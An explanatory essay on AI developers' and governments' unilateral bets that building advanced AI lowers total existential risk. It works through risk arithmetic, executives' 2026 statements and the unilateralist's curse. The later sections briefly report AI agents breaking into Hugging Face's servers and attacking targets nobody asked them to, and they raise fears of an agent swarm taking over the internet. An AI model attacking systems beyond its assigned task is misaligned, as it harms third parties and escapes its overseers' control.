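# Unilateral decisions to trade AI risk against other risks on humanity's behalf

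## What it means to trade AI risk against other risks

Some companies are building advanced AI, meaning systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work, even though they believe it could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. They think humanity would be in more danger if they didn't build it. One reason they give is that advanced AI would protect people against other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Another is that a less careful developer would build it first if they stopped. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's work as "a calculated bet" of this kind.

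The bet risks the lives of people who had no part in making it. Governments are in a similar position when they fund or permit the work, and a single researcher with a dangerous result sometimes is too. In each case, one party weighs one danger to everyone against the other and acts on its own judgment.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), describes three ways this loss could happen without extinction. Humanity could stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a badly flawed form, or reach it in good form and later ruin its prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everyone. Under Bostrom's classification, so would a stable world regime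 that blocked further technology forever, which means that both building AI and deciding not to build it can carry existential risk.

Nobody can measure such a risk by counting past cases. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, told interviewer Andy Fitch that because we cannot run trials, estimates have to rest on the best available evidence and a good deal of conjecture. A figure like "6%" is a degree of belief, and two careful people can give very different figures.

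A risk tradeoff means accepting or creating one risk to reduce another. In 2019, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group, analysed a programme to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives, which would lower the risk of a collision but might raise the risk of nuclear war. The test in GCRI's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* is whether such a step lowers one risk by more than it raises the other. Baum thought the programme would probably raise total risk, but he had low confidence in this, mainly because nobody knows how to quantify the risk of war. Asteroid collisions are perhaps the best quantified global catastrophic risk. GCRI names advanced AI as another case, and there the estimates on both sides of the comparison are much more speculative.

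Applying Baum's test to AI requires a net-risk judgment about whether building advanced AI raises or lowers total existential risk, including its effect on other risks. The judgment that it lowers total risk is fairly common. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, found five speakers who reasoned that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could neutralise threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

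The judgment becomes a unilateral decision when one actor can act on it regardless of what the others affected think. Such a decision need not be hasty or secret. A government could consult its entire electorate and still act unilaterally towards everyone who lives elsewhere.

### The arithmetic

Let r be the existential risk over some fixed period, say a century, if nobody builds advanced AI. Let a be the risk that advanced AI itself causes an existential catastrophe, and let s be the other risk that remains if it does not. Humanity comes through the period only if it survives the AI, which has probability 1 − a, and also survives everything else, which has probability 1 − s. The total risk with AI is one minus the product of the two, so building lowers total risk if

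1 − (1 − a)(1 − s) < r.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without advanced AI, the risk is r = 12%. With it, benefits such as AI-designed vaccines and better diplomacy cut that risk to s = 4%, but AI adds a risk of its own, a. If a = 6%, the total risk with AI is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or 9.8%, so building AI reduces the total. If a = 10%, the total is 13.6%, which is higher than the original 12%. The break-even AI risk, which leaves total risk unchanged, is (r − s)/(1 − s) = 0.08/0.96, or 8.3%.

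Now take five parties, each able to build. They agree on r and s and disagree only about a.

| Estimate of a | Total risk if AI is built | Against 12% without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | lower |
| 2% | 5.9% | lower |
| 5% | 8.8% | lower |
| 20% | 23.2% | higher |
| 60% | 61.6% | higher |

Three of them conclude that building makes humanity safer and two conclude that it makes things far worse, though none has made an arithmetic mistake.

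Real estimates vary about as widely. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). That seems to put their estimate at 60% or higher. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the Washington State public-affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of MIRI puts the median among surveyed AI researchers at something like 10%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. The survey median and Hinton's range are second-hand here, and the figures may not all refer to the same period or event, so they aren't suitable for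 direct use in the formula. But with r and s as in the example, a person whose estimate of a moved from 10% to 8% would switch from opposing the project to favouring it, and few people can claim to know a that precisely.

### What moves the break-even point

The decision depends on r and s as much as on a, because r and s determine the 8.3% break-even. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. That total includes the risk from machine intelligence, which r leaves out, so an r of 12% is probably high for someone who holds such a view. If r is 6% and s is still 4%, the break-even AI risk falls to 2.1%. The party that puts AI risk at 5% then changes its decision, while the party that puts it at 2% only just keeps the same one. Two developers who agree about AI can therefore reach opposite decisions because they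 disagree about another risk, such as pandemics.

A developer who fears a careless rival uses a different baseline, in which the rival builds AI if the developer doesn't. Suppose the rival's AI would carry a 10% risk. If the developer stands aside, the total risk to humanity is then 13.6%, rather than the example's 12% with no AI. A developer who estimates its own AI's risk, a, at 9% gets a total of 12.6% and goes ahead, although everyone would be safer if neither built. The reasoning also holds only if the careful developer replaces the rival. If both build, and their risks are independent, the total is 21.4%.

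A developer who compares only building now with never building can miss a better option, which is to build later. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that delay tends to lower total existential risk if AI risk is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. Delay gives more time for safety research, but it also leaves people exposed to the other risks for longer. In the running example, a risk of 12% spread evenly over a century comes to about 1.3% in the first decade. If ten years of safety research would cut a from 10% to 6%, and s stays at 4%, then waiting a decade before building gives a total risk of roughly 10.9%, compared with 13.6% for building now and 12% for never building.

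The trade also depends on what is counted. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets existential risk aside and asks what would lengthen the lives of people who already exist. He argues that both launching superintelligence and forgoing it are risky, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and medicine devised by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, the launch still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

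On that measure, even the party at 60% should build, but with the same beliefs about AI, it should refuse if it cares about existential risk. The first result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, Bostrom's formula would give a limit of one in three, and the party would refuse on either measure. Bostrom also leaves the interests of future generations for later work, although in his earlier writing those interests are most of what makes extinction worse than other disasters.

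### Who can decide alone

Firms, individual researchers and states can each take a step of this kind, but not the same step.

A firm can choose to train a model or to stop training it. In its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. It also reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI presents both the building and the pause as its own decisions.

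An individual researcher rarely has the computing power to train a leading model, but can publish a method or release a finished model's parameters, and nobody can take either back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a historical parallel. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was the greater danger and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb project, because he had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat (r in the formula) and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively (a).

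A government can authorise the work or forbid it, and it authorises the work by default when it requires no permission. According to TVW, President Trump signed executive orders to limit AI regulation by American states. At the federal level, he chose a voluntary partnership over a strict mandate, with developers letting intelligence agencies screen leading models before release. That leaves much of the decision with the firms. A licensing law would move it to the government, which would then be deciding for people in other countries too.

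### Three different faults

Critics of such decisions often treat three separate complaints as one: that the decision-maker has misjudged the odds, that it is acting for its own benefit, and that it has no right to decide. Each can be true without the others, so a decision-maker that resolves one may still be open to the other two.

If the true value of a is 20% but a firm builds on an estimate of 5%, the firm raises total risk from 12% to 23.2% while believing that it has lowered the risk to 8.8%. Better evidence and outside review can help correct such errors, but a group can go wrong even when no member's estimate is biased, because if any one member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this pattern the unilateralist's curse.

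Selfishness is a separate fault from misjudging the risk. A firm could correctly put a at 20%, accept that building raises total risk to 23.2%, and build anyway for the money. Outsiders will often struggle to tell such a firm from one that sincerely builds to reduce risk. Anthropic, for instance, writes that commercial success is central to its mission because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. That may well be true, but it gives the company a safety reason and a commercial reason for the same action, so the action is poor evidence of which one motivated it.

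Even if the party at 5% has the odds right and wants nothing for itself, it may lack standing, meaning a right to make this decision for other people. Standing is different from the power to carry out the decision or the skill to judge it well. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose whether to have a dangerous operation. That patient chooses for himself, whereas a developer who goes ahead alone is more like a surgeon who operates on everybody, including people who refused.

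A departing employee quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* seems to have had something like this in mind when saying that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Good odds would not fully answer that charge. OpenAI itself writes that society must determine how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but until society has some way to do so, the companies keep making choices that affect the answer. Letting elected governments decide would only partly help. Ord pointed out to Fitch that most of the people affected by government decisions today cannot vote, some because they are children and many more because they are not yet born.

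Suppose each of the five parties can build without the others. Whose estimate decides whether anyone builds, and do real firms, researchers and states behave this way? What does the party that estimates 1% owe the party that estimates 60% before it acts? If building does lower everyone's risk, may anyone still refuse? Can a party justify building with an estimate it cannot prove to others? Perhaps no single party should decide. Some institution would then have to, and it would need a rule for turning estimates of 1% and 60% into a yes or a no. A party that holds back also determines how much risk everyone else faces, so it may owe the same justification as the party that builds.

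## What AI company leaders have claimed

The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly said that their technology is dangerous. They have given three kinds of reasons for building it anyway: AI would reduce other threats to humanity's survival, a worse actor would build it if they didn't, and delay would deprive people of cures and wealth. The third isn't a risk tradeoff, because a cure for cancer wouldn't make extinction less likely the way a vaccine against an engineered plague would.

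Most of the detail comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who published essays on the subject in January, September and November 2026. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has discussed what AI could do for medicine and energy and how it could go wrong. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei in September, but their posts discussed how fast to build AI and gave no reasons for building it.

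### Protection against other dangers

The argument that AI would make humanity safer overall needs three premises:

1. Without advanced AI, humanity faces a substantial existential risk from things such as war and pandemics (r in the formula).
2. Advanced AI would remove much of that risk, leaving only s.
3. AI would remove more risk than it adds, so a is below the break-even.

Hassabis has come close to claiming that AI would reduce other risks. At Stanford's business school in May 2026, he said that AI could cure diseases, address climate change or unlock fusion energy, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026). In the newspaper's account, he claimed only benefits, and didn't argue that humanity needs AI to survive climate change or estimate how much danger AI would remove.

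He also said that people could use the same models to design pathogens or launch cyberattacks, so AI might make pandemics more likely as well as easier to treat. In the running example, AI cuts the other risks from 12% to 4%. If they fell only to 10% because of malicious uses of AI, the break-even AI risk would drop from 8.3% to 2.2%, and the party that estimates AI risk at 5% would no longer build.

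In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about a renaissance of democracy and freedom. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he also recalled having suggested that AI could contribute to global peace. Peace would lower r if it made nuclear war less likely, but he lists it with neuroscience and economic development as another possible benefit of AI.

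In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September that developers need more powerful AI to make later AI safer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

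Both men are talking about dangers that exist only if someone builds AI, so those dangers aren't part of r, the risk if nobody builds it. Protecting people from other AI is therefore a reason to build AI only if someone else is going to build dangerous AI anyway.

### A worse actor would build it

Amodei has made the argument about rivals repeatedly in 2026. The version in *The Adolescence of Technology* runs roughly as follows, with the last two premises filled in from his other statements:

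1. If one company stops, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast.
2. If every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian countries will keep going.
3. Nobody has a way to persuade or compel those countries to stop.
4. AI would be more dangerous in their hands than in the hands of a careful company in a democracy.
5. A careful company that builds AI makes the outcome safer, and doesn't just add another dangerous project.

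In September he wrote that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The same day he told Anderson Cooper of CNN that if development goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", making the probability of things going wrong very high, though he gave no figure. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* gives his answers at length.

The claim that other companies would carry on is plausible, since several are already competing to build such systems. Amodei adds that the recipe is very simple, needing little more than the right combination of data and computing power. As for authoritarian countries, he can't see how anyone could convince them to stop, because AI has enormous economic and military value and no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists.

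This argument is reasonable, but it resembles one he criticises in the same essay. He complains that people who think AI will inevitably seize power treat a vague argument about incentives as proof, yet his own pessimism about an international agreement is also a prediction from incentives. He sounded less certain in September, when he was asked about agreeing with rivals such as China to limit the speed of AI progress. He said he didn't know whether it was possible, "but we should try", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

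Amodei also thinks that democracies can slow authoritarian states down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. If that's true, democracies can use this lead to develop AI more cautiously, and they have options besides racing and surrendering. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog thezvi, thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises an objection to the claim that AI would be more dangerous in authoritarian hands. Authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people, so an authoritarian state may be repressive at home without threatening anyone abroad. Amodei concedes that Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. The objection is weaker if powerful AI would let one state dominate all the others, because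 a government might then take an opportunity it doesn't have today. Amodei raises this possibility as a question, and his argument depends heavily on the answer.

"The wrong people" might also be careless competitors in the same country. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in September that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan reported. A careless company makes an accident more likely, while an authoritarian government might build its AI as safely as anyone else and then use it to make its rule permanent, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

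Fear of a permanent dictatorship can justify accepting much more AI risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an authoritarian state's AI would carry a 6% risk of an accident and, if there is no accident, a 10% risk of permanent dictatorship. If the state builds and the company doesn't, the total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.96, or 18.8%. If the company could prevent this by building first, doing so would lower the total risk as long as its own AI risk was below 15.4%, compared with the original break-even of 8.3%.

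That calculation assumes that the company's AI could never itself lead to a dictatorship, but Amodei doesn't assume this. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes, he named AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large datacenters and could influence enormous numbers of users. If the company's AI had a 5% risk of leading to a dictatorship, the limit would fall from 15.4% to 10.9%.

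In the November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He doesn't claim that Anthropic reduces risk mainly by finishing first. As evidence, he says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that because Anthropic is running both the race to be careful and the race to superintelligence, it draws its competitors into both.

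The benefit would have to be large to make up for a second dangerous project. In the running example, a careless rival whose AI carries a 10% risk brings the total risk to 13.6% if it builds alone. Suppose a careful company also builds an AI, adding an independent 6% risk. The company's example would have to cut the rival's risk from 10% to about 4.3% to keep the total at 13.6%. Amodei's recruiting stories suggest that companies copy one another, but they can't show an effect that large.

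### The cost of delay

Amodei argues against delaying AI partly from his family's experience of illness. His father died in 2006 of a disease that became curable a few years later, when a new treatment raised the recovery rate from 50 to 95 percent, according to The Decoder. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He claims that AI will bring many more cures and much more wealth, and that losing these by stopping AI would be bad enough to justify the risk of going ahead.

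The family history is good evidence that people can die because a cure comes a few years late. It's much weaker evidence for the forecast that AI will cure most major diseases within a decade. CBS News reports that Amodei opposes a complete ban partly because people would never get the medical cures. That reason is weaker against a temporary pause, which would only delay them.

In the same interview, Amodei said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, according to *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Comparing the two requires a common measure. Bostrom's calculation in years of life would support him even if the risk were enormous, but it left out future generations. AI could also be worth the risk without making humanity safer. A company that builds AI for this reason is exposing other people to extra danger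 because it thinks the benefits to them justify it.

### The "cosmic dice" reply

In the November essay, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. With the right choices, he writes, "we can make them very small". He thinks people are fundamentally wrong to imagine that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with the same chance of disaster whatever anyone does. He told Cooper much the same in September, saying that a figure such as 10% obscures the difference between right paths, where the chance of disaster is very low, and wrong paths, where it could be even higher than 10%.

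He is right that a isn't a constant of nature. A developer that tests its models and holds back the dangerous ones presumably creates less risk than one that doesn't. But anyone deciding whether to build still needs an estimate of a, and that estimate now depends on which path people will take:

a = p × (risk on the right path) + (1 − p) × (risk on the wrong path),

where p is the probability that they take the right one. Suppose the risk is 2% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one. If p is 90%, then a is 4.8%, and building lowers total risk in the running example. If p is 70%, then a is 10.4%, and building raises it. The two cases divide at a p of about 77%. People who agree completely about the technology can therefore disagree about whether to build it, because some of them trust the builders more than others do.

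A builder that gives a low estimate of a is therefore partly vouching for its own future conduct, and for other people's. According to The Tribune, Amodei told Cooper that taking the right paths requires the industry, and to some extent the world, to work together, and Anthropic can't make that happen alone. In January, Amodei wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to impose any restraints on it. That doesn't suggest a high p. Most people have little influence over which path the companies take, so the picture of dice describes their position fairly well.

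The risk also may not be very small even on the right path. Amodei described training AI to follow instructions as more an art than a science, and said that many things can go wrong in the process. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on getting AI to do what people intend. According to Nolan, he wrote in September that Anthropic still had no plan for doing this with a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. If the risk were 10% on the right path instead of 2%, no amount of good conduct would bring a below the example's break-even.

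Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism. He accepts that careless builders can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or why Amodei would discover that he was wrong and then stop.

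Anthropic's past conduct is some evidence about how far to trust that promise. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says it doesn't always. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This mixed record makes it hard to treat the promise as certain, though it doesn't establish a value of p.

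### A contrary account from inside

Jacob Coxon was the departing employee who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* reports that he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving the industry, after three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his statement, he gave a short version of the worse-actor argument as Anthropic's reason for continuing. He wrote that people there understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build AI themselves, "despite the risk". He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the stakes.

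Coxon considers that argument far too weak to justify the decision based on it. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thought a better one existed. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and Coxon believed such warnings had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. He admitted that stopping a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, and that the world didn't seem to be on track to prevent such a race.

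He also objected to who was deciding, writing that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). Amodei partly shares this concern. He told CBS News that he was uncomfortable with a private company building the technology and would favour some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments.

Coxon's statement is much better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of how large the risk is. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that some executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Two current employees supported parts of this account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and Marks wrote, in a personal capacity, that more senior employees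 are more concerned, according to Nolan. Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. He therefore gave up money by speaking out when he did, which suggests he was sincere.

Hubinger's estimate covers AI from every developer, not just Anthropic. He considers the company's work very dangerous, but he could consistently stay there if he believes the figure would be even higher without Anthropic. According to The Next Web, he wrote that the company is trying its best.

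Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He added that Coxon had criticised the industry for moving too fast and hadn't been calling out Anthropic. That is a generous reading, since Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

### How the positions moved during 2026

In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought it could be slowed only slightly, using the time that chip controls would gain. By 12 September he was writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Under this approach, which he calls pacing, developers would continue training models but take enough time over each one for safety work to keep up.

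In early June, Anthropic called for slowing or suspending AI development, according to The Straits Times. That month Amodei told ABC News that the government should have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe AI, as Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reports. In late July, Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up. At about the same time, Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help set a deliberate pace.

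Amodei gave two reasons for his September position. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He said he hadn't supported slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

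These are reasons to think that a is higher than it seemed, or that delay would lower it more, but not that authoritarian countries have become more willing to stop. If the democracies could safely slow by a year or two in September, they probably could in January too, so Amodei's earlier claim that substantial slowing was untenable may have been too strong.

Altman and Musk endorsed the September essay within days. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Hindustan Times. Altman wrote that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports.

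Hassabis's position seems to have changed less. In May he said the public was right to worry about AI safety, and he wanted more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years. In October he described recent hacks by AI agents as the first of many and warned of serious disruption unless security improved, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He still wanted to balance regulating AI with seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

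In November, Amodei proposed legislation to limit the pace of AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. If Amodei says yes, his main objection is that others won't join; if he says no, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely, since such a pause would leave no worse actor to build it first.

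## Why the most optimistic estimate decides

Even if the heads of the AI companies all sincerely want AI to make humanity safer, one of them may still build it when it makes humanity less safe, because building takes only one company. In the running example, the party that puts AI risk at 1% would build even if the other four all put it at 60%.

This is the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues used a simple model to show how strong it is, even in small groups.

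### The model

Suppose N developers can each build an AI, and each wants only what is best for everyone. Let V* be the true value of building, measured as the change in humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If V* is negative, nobody should build. The developers don't know V*, but each has an estimate equal to V* plus an independent random error d. F(x) is the probability that an error is x or less.

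A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the "true" change in its probability needs a definition. *The Optimizer’s Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on a closely related problem, takes the true value to be the expected value that an analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A developer's error is then the gap between its estimate and the one such an analysis would give.

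The chance that somebody builds follows in four steps:

1. A developer builds if its estimate, V* + d, is above zero. That happens when d is greater than −V*.
2. The error is −V* or less with probability F(−V*), so the developer holds back with that probability.
3. Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N developers hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N.
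4. In every other case at least one of them builds, so the probability of that is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues use an example in which V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the probability that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 1 − 0.841^4, or 49.9%. Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% with four actors, but strictly it takes five, which raises it to 58%.

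### Five developers and a small loss

Now suppose that building AI would lower humanity's chance of coming through the century from 88% to 86%. In the running example, this happens when the true AI risk is 10.4%, above the break-even of 8.3%. Suppose also that the errors in developers' estimates of this change have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer then builds by mistake if its estimate is too optimistic by more than 2 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. F(0.4) is 0.655, so one developer makes this mistake 34% of the time.

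| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that at least one does, if V* = −1 and the standard deviation is 1 | Same chance, if V* = −2 points and the standard deviation is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 34% |
| 2 | 29% | 57% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 82% |
| 5 | 58% | 88% |
| 10 | 82% | 98.5% |

Most of the increase in the chance of a wrong decision comes from the first few developers. In the AI case, going from one developer to two adds about 23 percentage points, while going from five to ten adds about 11.

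The highest of five such estimates is on average 5.8 points above the truth. The most optimistic developer therefore expects, on average, a gain of nearly 4 points from a project that would really bring a loss of 2. In the running example, this developer thinks AI risk is about 4.4% when it is really 10.4%, so it could sincerely tell the public that it was making everyone safer.

Better research would help, but perhaps less than hoped. If it cut the standard deviation of the errors from 5 points to 2, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one of five developers would build when it shouldn't.

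The curse is weaker for projects that are clearly very harmful. If building were really 10 points worse than not building, at least one of the five would go ahead 11% of the time, and if it were 20 points worse, only about once in 6,000 times. But these figures assume that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In the running example, the five parties put AI risk anywhere from 1% to 60%, so whatever the truth is, at least one of them is wrong by more than 29 points. If errors of that size are common, somebody may well build a very dangerous AI.

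### A bias in the group

The model shows that a group of such developers builds too often. It doesn't follow that any particular developer who builds is wrong.

Suppose instead that building would really raise humanity's chances by 2 points. A single developer would wrongly hold back 34% of the time, but all five would do so only 0.5% of the time. At least one of the five therefore builds the beneficial AI 99.5% of the time, but at least one also builds the harmful AI 88% of the time, because that takes only one mistaken developer.

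The group's behaviour is therefore very weak evidence about whether building was a good idea. If the AI had a 50% chance of being beneficial to begin with, learning that at least one of the five developers had built it would raise that chance to just 53%. If there were only one developer, its decision to build would raise the chance to 66%.

The other four developers' decisions make a big difference. On the same assumptions, a developer who built when the other four held back would be right only about 13% of the time. That figure is sensitive to how common beneficial projects are. If they were ten times as common as harmful ones, the lone builder would be right 59% of the time.

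### Why nobody has to be biased or selfish

Each developer in the model is as likely to guess too low as too high, but the group still errs towards building because the highest estimate decides. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of a more general result. When everyone is estimating the same thing, the proof starts from the fact that the highest estimate is never below the first developer's estimate and is sometimes above it. The first developer's errors average zero, so the errors in the highest estimate must average more than zero.

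The problem remains even if the developers lean towards caution. If all five underestimated the AI's value by 2 points on average, a single developer would build the harmful AI only 21% of the time, but at least one of the five would do so 70% of the time. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), proves that the probability of at least one actor going ahead approaches 100% as the number of actors grows. This holds for any distribution of errors, unless there is a limit to how much anyone can overestimate the project's value and the project's harm exceeds that limit. For instance, if no developer overestimated the value by more than 1 point, nobody would build an AI with a true value of −2.

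Selfishness makes things worse. Suppose each of the five developers would build for the money unless it expected a loss of more than 3 points. The chance that at least one of them builds the harmful AI would then rise from 88% to 99%. But the chance would still be 88% if every developer were sincere.

Bostrom and colleagues add that the curse is worse when nobody can undo the action. People can waste a lot of effort reversing a mistaken project, or repeatedly undoing each other's work, but that loss is limited, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. A decision to hold back is easy to reverse, because a developer that declines to build the AI this year can build it next year. If all five developers reconsidered once and made fresh, independent errors, there would be ten chances to go wrong, and the probability of building the harmful AI would rise to 98.5%.

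### The winner's curse

Economists knew a version of this problem from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, but their experts' estimates of its value differ widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner tends to have overestimated, even if the experts are right on average. According to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988), three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described this effect, known as the winner's curse, in 1971.

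Thaler also describes an experiment in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids in the 48 auctions averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. As in the example of the five gloomy developers, the typical student was too pessimistic, but the winner still paid too much.

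Thaler explains that the winner of an auction may lose money or make a smaller profit than it expected. Similarly, an AI project may do net harm or bring a smaller benefit than its developer expected. If building AI adds 2 percentage points to humanity's chances, the most optimistic of five developers will, on average, expect a gain of nearly 8. The project is still worthwhile, but anyone who accepted other harms for the sake of 8 points has accepted too much for a gain of 2.

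Fully rational bidders would avoid the curse by working out what the land was probably worth if every rival had valued it less, and lowering their bids accordingly. A developer could likewise require a higher estimate before it builds. People seem to find this difficult. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. With more rivals they bid more aggressively, when they should have become more cautious. In a similar experiment, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their trade but not in the laboratory. AI developers have no earlier launches of superintelligence to learn such rules from.

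The evidence from real auctions is less clear. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the research, reports that economists have often debated whether the curse exists in them. Thaler cites an analysis of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. A second analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, found that the companies made money overall, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have made more by bidding less.

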